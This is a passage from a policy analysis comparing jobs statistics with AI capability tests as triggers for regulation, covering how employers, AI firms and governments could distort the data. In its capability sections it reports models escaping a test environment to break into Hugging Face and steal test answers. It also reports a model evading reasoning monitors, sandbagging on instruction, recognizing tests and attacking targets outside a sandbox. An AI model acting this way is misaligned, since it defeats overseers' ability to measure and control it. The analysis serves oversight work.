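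This problem is smaller if the duty depends on a national total. An employer with 400 AI layoffs would change the 2026 Challenger count by 0.3 percent, so lying would hardly affect whether a trigger fired. But one announcement of 30,000 cuts would equal about a fifth of the year's total, and an industry association could encourage all its members to describe layoffs the same way. A backtest of self-reported data is also unreliable, because reports may become less accurate once the duty exists.

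### How employers could avoid being counted

Employers could also stay below a layoff threshold by spreading out their cuts. California requires notice when a workplace lays off at least 50 employees within 30 days. A large workplace could lay off 49 people every 31 days, or 588 in a year, without reaching that threshold. Some companies already make repeated small cuts for other reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that the jobs site Glassdoor calls them "forever layoffs" because they continue all year and attract little attention.

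An employer that freezes hiring would not have to give notice. An earlier version of SB 951 required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI, and it counted contractors who had worked for at least six months. The signed law covers only employees and replaces the hiring notice with a state report, due by January 2028, that may recommend such a notice. An employer could therefore move work to contractors and later end their contracts without giving notice.

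| What the employer does | How it might show | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Calls AI layoffs a reorganization | The company tells investors that AI is saving labor but tells the state nothing | Audits that compare the two, with penalties for false reports |
| Spreads layoffs over many small rounds | Unemployment claims from its workers keep arriving without a notice | Count layoffs over 12 months |
| Stops hiring | Jobs disappear from tax records but few people claim benefits | Use tax records that count filled jobs in each occupation |
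| Moves work to contractors | Payroll falls while payments to contractors rise | Count long-term contractors as workers |
| Credits AI with ordinary cuts | The company has bought little AI and cannot name the tasks it does | Require details of the tasks and the AI supplier, then check the invoices |

New York's proposed Automation Displacement Protection Act would use some of these defenses. It would count job losses over any 12-month period and require employers to describe the tasks that AI will take over. Employers would also have to name the supplier, so an auditor could check what the company bought and when. Willful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, and violators could lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. California dropped a similar requirement to name the supplier, and its law requires employers to disclose only the type of AI system.

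Audits matter because complaints reveal few violations. The agency that enforces New York City's law on AI in hiring received only two complaints in two years and identified one problem. When the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies, they found more potential violations than the agency had, according to Recording Law's *New York AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Layoffs would be even harder to police by complaint, because a worker rarely knows why a manager eliminated the job. Ogletree Deakins (2026) noted that an early version of SB 951 would have let California's labor commissioner examine employers' books and records, access an auditor would need.

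Audits cannot settle every case, because companies often make a decision for several reasons, and an employer that expected an audit could avoid mentioning AI in its internal memos. Auditing a small random sample of employers would still help officials estimate how much employers underreport.

### AI companies and their usage data

AI companies have mixed incentives. If a trigger would tax or restrict them, they benefit when their products appear to replace few workers, but they also want investors to see those products heavily used. Since they control the data, they could affect an indicator just by changing how they classify it.

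Suppose an indicator gives full weight to tasks that AI completes alone and half weight to tasks that people do with AI, as Anthropic's measure of observed exposure does. In one occupation, AI completes 20 percent of tasks alone and helps with another 20 percent:

Score = 0.20 + 0.20/2 = 0.30

The company then decides that half of the automated tasks were really collaboration, because a person looked at the result:

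Score = 0.10 + 0.30/2 = 0.25

The new classification lowers the score by a sixth, although nobody has used AI differently. An auditor with access to a sample of the underlying conversations could apply the old classification and find the discrepancy. The law should also require companies to publish results under both the old and new methods whenever they make a change.

Voluntary reporting would add another weakness, because the companies whose products were replacing the most workers might be the first to decline. The *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd, would let AI providers and their business customers voluntarily give the Labor Department aggregated data on how people use AI.

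Customers can distort usage data too. According to *Human Resources Director*, Amazon workers started gaming an internal leaderboard of AI use. If employees run AI on pointless tasks to impress a manager, the AI company will record usage that replaced no work.

Representative Casar's tax bill, H.R. 10044, guards against one kind of manipulation by charging companies the larger of two amounts, one based on tokens and the other on AI sales. Casar told the New York Times, in the interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that this would stop them from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token."

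The company in the earlier example, with $10 billion in AI sales and tokens worth $12 billion, would owe $300 million at the bill's starting rates. Halving the reported value of its tokens would save nothing, because the tax on sales was already higher. If the company instead bundled AI with other software and reported only $5 billion of AI sales, the tax on sales would fall to $150 million. It would then owe the $240 million tax on tokens, saving $60 million instead of $150 million.

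To save more, the company would have to understate both figures, which is harder but still possible because both come from its own accounts. The rule protects only the amount of tax, but the rates depend on U-4. An AI company cannot change U-4, though a government might.

### Governments

The president fired the BLS commissioner in August 2025, and the agency lost its outside advisory committees the same year. Neither event shows that anyone altered a figure. Secretly changing the unemployment rate would be difficult, because Census Bureau interviewers collect the answers and many staff members handle them before publication. The greater risk is pressure on the people who set methods, budgets and publication dates. An official who has seen a commissioner fired may hesitate to publish a figure that would trigger an expensive program or restrict an industry the president favors.

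Governments may sometimes want high figures. A state might prefer a high unemployment rate if the federal government would pay for the extra unemployment benefits, as under Senator Wyden's bill. A president who wanted more control over AI companies might also welcome a trigger that provided it.

Small technical choices can decide whether a trigger fires. When the Department of Labor changed its rounding method for Extended Benefits in 2011, some states that would have narrowly missed the threshold could meet it. The choice of data series matters too. In October 2026, U-4 was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the headline unemployment rate, so switching a trigger from U-4 to the headline rate would have had the same effect as raising its threshold by 0.3 points.

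A law can limit this discretion by naming the exact series, formula and rounding method. But a fixed definition can become outdated as BLS improves its surveys. A reasonable compromise is to require BLS to run the old and new versions of a survey side by side, as it already plans to do for online responses. The trigger would use the old version until an independent panel has worked out how to adjust the threshold.

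Governments could also evade the commitment by suspending the duty rather than manipulating the data. Suspension would sometimes be justified, such as when a month of data was missing or a pandemic had plainly caused the job losses. But an open-ended power to suspend would let officials cancel the commitment whenever it became inconvenient. The law could instead list the permitted grounds, require a published explanation, and end each suspension after 90 days unless Congress voted to extend it. Congress could still repeal the law, however it was worded.

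Data from outside the federal government would make interference easier to notice. If the national unemployment rate stayed flat while state benefit claims rose and private payroll records showed fewer jobs, economists would ask why. The cause might be innocent, such as people leaving the labor force, so the discrepancy should prompt an investigation before anyone assumes fraud.

### Which data are hardest to manipulate

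The table runs from the hardest series to manipulate to the easiest.

| Series | How someone could move it | Why that is hard or easy |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly employment tax records | Employers file false returns | Thousands would have to break tax law, and workers' benefit claims could expose them |
| National unemployment rate | The federal government changes the method | Companies have almost no influence, but officials could apply pressure |
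| Unemployment claims | Employers discourage claims, or workers choose a different occupation on the form | The total is hard to move, but the split by occupation is easier |
| Private payroll records | The payroll company changes its sample or method | One company decides, although its clients need accurate payrolls |
| AI companies' usage data | The company reclassifies or withholds data | One company decides, and it may face the duty |
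| AI disclosures on layoff notices | The employer leaves a box blank | It costs nothing unless somebody audits the answer |
| Challenger's AI count | The employer changes its public explanation | It needs only a different press release |

Tax records and the unemployment rate are hard to manipulate partly because they cover so many people. To move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, about 170,000 people would have to lose or find jobs, which is far more than most companies employ. Neither source records whether AI was responsible for a job loss, so employers can't skew the data by misreporting the cause, but the data also can't be used to identify it.

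Adding occupations to the tax records, as Palagashvili suggested to senators, would help identify job losses caused by AI, but it would also let employers distort the data by changing job titles. An insurer could rename its claims processors "AI operations associates" so that they were counted in a growing occupation. Recording occupations would still be worthwhile, because auditors could check job titles against pay and duties more easily than they could check a manager's reasons for a layoff.

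Using several sources also helps, especially if the trigger requires two out of three data series to meet its threshold. Anyone trying to fire or block the trigger then has to manipulate at least two series, assuming the unmanipulated figures agree. Manipulating one series would be enough to fire a trigger that requires only one, or to block a trigger that requires all three. The series should come from different organizations, such as BLS, the state benefit agencies and a payroll company, so that no single employer or official can control two of them. Employers' statements about AI are too easy to change to be one of the three, though they could help auditors decide where to look.

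## Comparing jobs data with tests of what models can do

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in a test, so it doesn't require finding out why a job disappeared. But in late 2026 the company that made the model usually designed, ran and interpreted the test itself, and it would have to delay or restrict its own product if the trigger fired.

### One threshold, from definition to safeguard

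GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI published its decisions as it made them, so the case shows how a capability trigger works at each step.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

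For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions. A model is Critical if it meets either one:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks that use them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

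Neither condition contains a number. "Many" systems could mean five or fifty, so no test score can fire this trigger by itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code from web pages. OpenAI's security experts then gave it the harder task of breaking into a widely used browser while they watched but offered no advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

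Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to rate Astra only High could have cited those findings.

OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it began adding safeguards before it had finished testing. Acting on a capability that cannot be ruled out is sensible when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. By the formula for weighing errors, if a miss would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the trigger should fire once the probability of Critical capability passes 5 percent.

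| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out Critical capability | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Was still assessing Astra | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | New training safeguards were in place | Restarted a large training run |
| September 1 | Astra met the Critical threshold | Announced limits on access to its most advanced cyber skills |
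| September 3 | Safeguards were sufficient | Released Astra |

OpenAI had another reason for caution, because two of its models had reportedly escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing some training for two weeks while staff secured the company's systems, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks.

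The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and it found in its own tests that Astra could sometimes evade them when told to. An independent regulator might have wanted that problem fixed before the release.

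### What Anthropic and Google promise

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. On February 24, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment.

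Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make biological weapons. It recommends stronger measures for more capable models, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

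A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and no competitor will soon have such a model.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks.

If Anthropic built such a model while a careless rival was three months behind, neither situation would apply, so the policy would not require a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but the company would make that decision at the time.

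Its reason for the change is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Karnofsky's proposed escape clause responds to the same problem. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development everywhere at once. The problem is real, but a promise that depends on rivals behaving well gives the least protection when competition is most intense.

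Anthropic also moved away from fixed tests in October 2024. Since then it has required an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious. The change makes the policy more adaptable, but outsiders can no longer check a published score against a published limit.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reported in September that Google had added lower, "tracked" levels beneath those for weapons and for models that act against their developers' intentions. Intermediate levels, like the steps in Senator Wyden's benefits bill, reduce the harm from a small error near a threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both the critical and the tracked levels. Google had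 initially withheld Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What the laws require

Three sets of rules were based on company frameworks. All three make part of a voluntary practice mandatory but let developers choose most of their own thresholds.

| Rule | Who is bound | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models; the strictest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
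| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act | Define risk levels, test models, usually bring in outside evaluators, and hold a model back if its risks are unacceptable |

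SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, but the developer can still weaken that framework. It must publish the new version and explain any important change within 30 days. Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal requirements such as SB 53, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The EU Code comes closest to a trigger that could stop a release, because signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead. They write the criteria for that decision themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk levels for the Code's four main dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI.

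### How test scores can mislead

A test stops being useful once models get almost everything right. Leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. OpenAI has retired the two cybersecurity tests it used for its High threshold and may soon retire two of its four biology tests at that level. Karnofsky foresaw in 2024 that easy tests would be reassuring only while models failed them, and that after that only much harder and more expensive tests could show whether models are dangerous.

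Scores can also rise because the answers were in a model's training data, which is called contamination. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then got in using a different published flaw recalled from its training data. In response, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination did not explain all of its improvement.

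#### Counting refusals

The scoring method can determine whether a model passes a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80 percent, based on experts' answers. Astra refused many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it not to help with dangerous biology. Its published scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that it refused or only partly answered. It therefore scores 63 percent if those 16 count as wrong and 86 percent if they are excluded.

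| Treatment of the 16 unanswered questions | Score | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38/60 = 63% | No |
| Leave them out | 38/44 = 86% | Yes |
| Count them as correct | 54/60 = 90% | Yes |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct when it compares the score with the threshold. This is cautious because someone might find a way around the refusals. A company that counted them as wrong could train its model to refuse more questions and report that the model had become less capable.

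A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better tools or more time might reveal more capability.

#### Models that recognize a test

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not strong evidence that the model was safe, since Astra might have behaved differently if the situation had not looked like a test.

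A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when testers are checking how it chooses to behave. Capability triggers have a related weakness, because a model could keep one from firing by deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model was able to do so without the monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra has used the ability to hide anything, but testers can no longer assume that a poor result reflects a model's best effort.

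Even small changes to a test can change its result. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. It would have exceeded a 5 percent threshold under the first set of instructions but not the second.

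#### Developers judging themselves

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, judged its safeguards good enough, and decided it could go on sale. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy normally make the final decisions. The policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out important information. It also requires one when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it.

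Companies have an obvious conflict of interest when they assess their own models, and the judgments are getting harder. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had passed one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like." After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought one of OpenAI's models might already have passed the Critical threshold. OpenAI later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as only High.

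OpenAI delayed Astra, a valuable product, because of its own tests, which is evidence against the most cynical view. But a company can also change the policy itself. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. There may be good reasons to update a threshold when models approach or reach it, but that is also when a company has the most to gain from loosening it.

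*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI has moved partly in that direction. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. They should be able to see more than Apollo did when it tested Astra for only three days, but OpenAI still makes the final decision.

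### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly AI models can reach a capability trigger that had seemed out of reach. Players get unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The setup is the software around the model, which can determine what the model remembers between moves and how it receives information about the game.

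If a law written in March had set a threshold of 75 percent, the same model would have set off the trigger with the adapted setup but not with the standard one. Its developer would argue for the standard setup, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. A regulator worried about misuse would prefer the adapted one, because criminals can also build software to get more out of a model. The regulator has the better argument for a safety trigger, since the danger depends on the most that someone can get the model to do.

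Choosing the trigger level would also have been hard. In March, 50 percent might have looked distant, but GPT-6.2 Astra passed it on both setups within eight months, so a duty that took a year to prepare for would have come too late.

The rise was also a poor indicator of what was happening to jobs, since economists had still seen no pickup in layoffs as of late 2026. If the benchmark had triggered payments to displaced workers, the money would have been available before many workers had been displaced.

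### Tests built from paid work

Two other tests are designed to measure something closer to employment. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their real work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

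At launch, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 83 percent. This gain would have been alarming if the scores directly predicted job losses.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, produced very different results. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent).

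Models have improved much since then, so neither set of scores describes the best models of December 2026. The two sets can still be usefully compared, because both tests used AI from the same few months. GDPval gives the model a clear assignment and the files it needs. The freelance projects are longer and often require several kinds of files to fit together. A model that can write most of the documents in an architect's office might therefore be unable to deliver a building design.

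There is little evidence yet that either test predicts employment. Employment also depends on whether employers trust the AI's work, whether they change how they operate, and what they do with the time they save. Anthropic's economists found that even in computing jobs, people used AI for far fewer tasks than it could in theory speed up. A high score might even coincide with more hiring if cheaper work attracted enough new customers.

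Researchers could compare each occupation's GDPval score with the later change in its employment. With only 44 occupations, the correlation would have to be about 0.3 or stronger to stand out from chance. They would also have to wait until around April 2028 to measure employment changes in the year after May 2026, because that is when the May 2027 occupational survey is due.

The freelance index is a useful addition to official data because payroll and unemployment claims data mostly miss freelancers. AI could do half the projects on a freelance website with hardly any effect on either measure.

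### The two kinds of trigger side by side

| | Jobs data | Capability tests | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | About 20 months to more than five years after a model's release | Before release, if the developer tests in time | Tests, because safeguards can start before outsiders get the model |
| Noise | About 0.2 points either way for the national unemployment rate | Often 10 points or more on a small test, plus the effect of the setup | National jobs data, because the method is stable and the error is known |
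| Ease of manipulation | One company can barely move a national rate | A developer can choose the tests, setup and scoring | Jobs data, unless outsiders run the tests |
| Who measures | A government agency | Mostly the developer, with invited outsiders | Jobs data, because the agency doesn't sell AI |
| Closeness to the danger | Close to lost work, far from weapons and cyberattacks | Close to weapons and cyberattacks, far from lost work | Depends on what the rule is for |
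| Public understanding | Most people know what unemployment means | Most benchmark names mean nothing to voters | Jobs data, because voters can recognize the harm |

The noise in a capability test comes partly from its size. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a score of 45 percent. If those targets are a random sample of similar ones, the 90 percent margin of error is:

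1.645 × √(0.455 × 0.545 / 22) ≈ 0.17, or 17 points

Testers can reduce this error by adding more targets. They can also repeat a test if they doubt the result, while BLS cannot survey last month again. But repeating a test does not remove errors caused by a bad setup or a contaminated test.

Jobs data is easier for the public to understand than capability tests, but by less than it seems. Few people know what a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench means, but "it broke into an up-to-date browser without help" is easy to understand. The unemployment rate can mislead people because it may fall when workers stop looking for jobs.

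#### The case for each

A rule that binds powerful companies needs a measure they cannot change, and supporters of jobs data can point out that an official figure is much harder for an AI company to control than a capability threshold. Decades of unemployment figures also let anyone check how often a proposed threshold would have been crossed. A capability threshold has no comparable history, and the tests behind it may last less than two years. During 2026, two of the leading developers rewrote their safety policies or began to. No AI company could have redefined unemployment, and even the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not have done so as easily.

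Jobs data can also show displacement, which benchmarks don't measure. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 70 percent without any visible wave of layoffs, so a legislature that wanted to limit displacement would have been wrong to treat the scores as evidence of it.

The argument for capability tests is about timing, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No employer had used it, so it could not have displaced anyone, yet it helped to break into another company's systems. Even with better surveys, faster publication or a lower threshold, no jobs figure would have moved before the break-in.

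Governments are already acting on what models can do, even without a settled rule. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Companies had few published rules to follow. A threshold set in advance would let companies prepare and give courts something to check, even if the tests behind it were imperfect.

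Capability tests are the better trigger for safety duties. Their weaknesses are serious, but lawmakers can reduce them, while no reform would let jobs data detect a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Jobs data are the better trigger for payments to workers and limits on displacement, because a high test score doesn't mean that anybody has lost work.

A capability trigger would be more trustworthy if its tests followed some of the practices that make official statistics credible. An independent body could keep its own secret tests, run them with the best available setup, and publish the scoring method before seeing the results. It would need access to models during development, because a test just before release would have missed the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

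## Watching work inside AI companies as an earlier signal

AI developers use their own models before anyone else can, so their researchers and engineers may be the first people whose work changes. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Measures of this automation are labor indicators because they track whether people or machines do that work, but they cover only a handful of companies.

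Tracking work inside AI companies avoids the longest delay in national jobs data, the wait for outside employers to adopt a model. It can also detect changes too small to show up in national figures. If the leading developers employed 10,000 researchers and AI replaced them all, the US unemployment rate would rise by about 0.006 percentage points, far less than the rate's margin of error.

This measure is also more closely tied to a danger that safety policies address. Nolan reported that the 1,200 AI company employees who asked for government help in July were especially worried about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. The measure is much less useful for detecting other dangers, such as AI help with weapons, or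 for tracking job losses outside AI companies.

### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

Company policies mostly define AI R&D automation as either AI being able to do a researcher's job or AI progress becoming much faster. The table gives the definitions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in mid-2025.

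| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical level) | An AI research scientist better than any human | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
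| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year |

OpenAI also had a lower threshold, called High, for a model that would help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. These definitions can change. Anthropic's 2026 policy refers to replacing all its researchers, and OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework.

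A simple formula connects the two kinds of definition. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly, and only the time people spend on the rest limits progress:

Speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of work AI does)

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, which meets Anthropic's threshold. Reaching OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up, would require AI to do 80 percent of the work. Real research would speed up less because experiments need computing power as well as people. AI could therefore replace every entry-level researcher at a company without bringing research near either threshold.

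Definitions based on AI replacing people have to specify how much help the AI may receive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern," which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Both statements can be true because an intern can ask for help, which the 35 percent figure excludes.

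### Deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold

Companies can survey their staff, test AI on research tasks, or measure how quickly their models improve. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that these methods may do little to establish whether a company has crossed the threshold when the result is close to it.

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

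METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

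A threshold of 2 falls well inside that range, so a company that waits for proof of a crossing could continue as before. A company that acts when it can't rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber skills, would have to add safeguards.

Attribution is a problem here too. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its contribution alone would bring the rate to about 1.7. With a threshold of 1.8, the overall pace would therefore trigger a commitment, but AI's contribution alone would not.

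Google, by contrast, found in October that AI was automating some parts of its research but had not significantly accelerated the process from start to finish. Yet on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI might have helped a lot without raising the overall pace, or the situation might have changed between the two statements. A regulator would need the same measurement from both dates to find out.

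#### Measuring the model instead of the work

Companies could also track pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much research they can do.

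Loss is still useful alongside a labor measure. If AI does a growing share of a company's research but loss falls no faster than before, automation probably isn't speeding up that stage of development.

### Why OpenAI's and Google's figures don't compare

The best-known figure for AI's role in research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period.

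In its September report, OpenAI explained how it had produced earlier success rates. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can matter when the success rate is near a threshold. Suppose agents complete 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 47, and have uncertain outcomes on 13. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 46 percent, but the true rate could be anything from 40 to 53 percent.

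The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers had changed what they delegated, so better delegation may explain some of the improvement. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. Switching to 80 percent monitoring would raise it to 68 percent, even if agents got no better at either task.

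About 88 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The remaining 12 percent isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 46 percent figure for AI working alone, because OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while Google's percentage covers code changes whether or not anyone tried to delegate them.

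One company could even report both figures for the same month. Suppose its staff make 1,000 code changes, each of which would take a person about three hours:

- They give 260 of these jobs to agents, which complete 120 without help. That is a success rate of 46 percent.
- People finish the 140 jobs at which the agents failed.
- People write or steer the other 740 from the beginning.

People contributed to 880 of the 1,000 changes, or 88 percent.

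### RAND's 50 percent marker

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, suggest that policymakers reassess their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. Plans that assume advanced AI is still a long way off would then need revision. A false alarm would do little harm because it would only prompt a reassessment, but the threshold still needs a definition of "substantially automate" and a way to calculate the percentage.

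Four published measures would produce very different results. One uses OpenAI's estimate that by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, which makes their share of the total 76 percent (3.1/4.1). Another is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August.

| Measure | Result | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' share of total working time, August | 76% | Yes |
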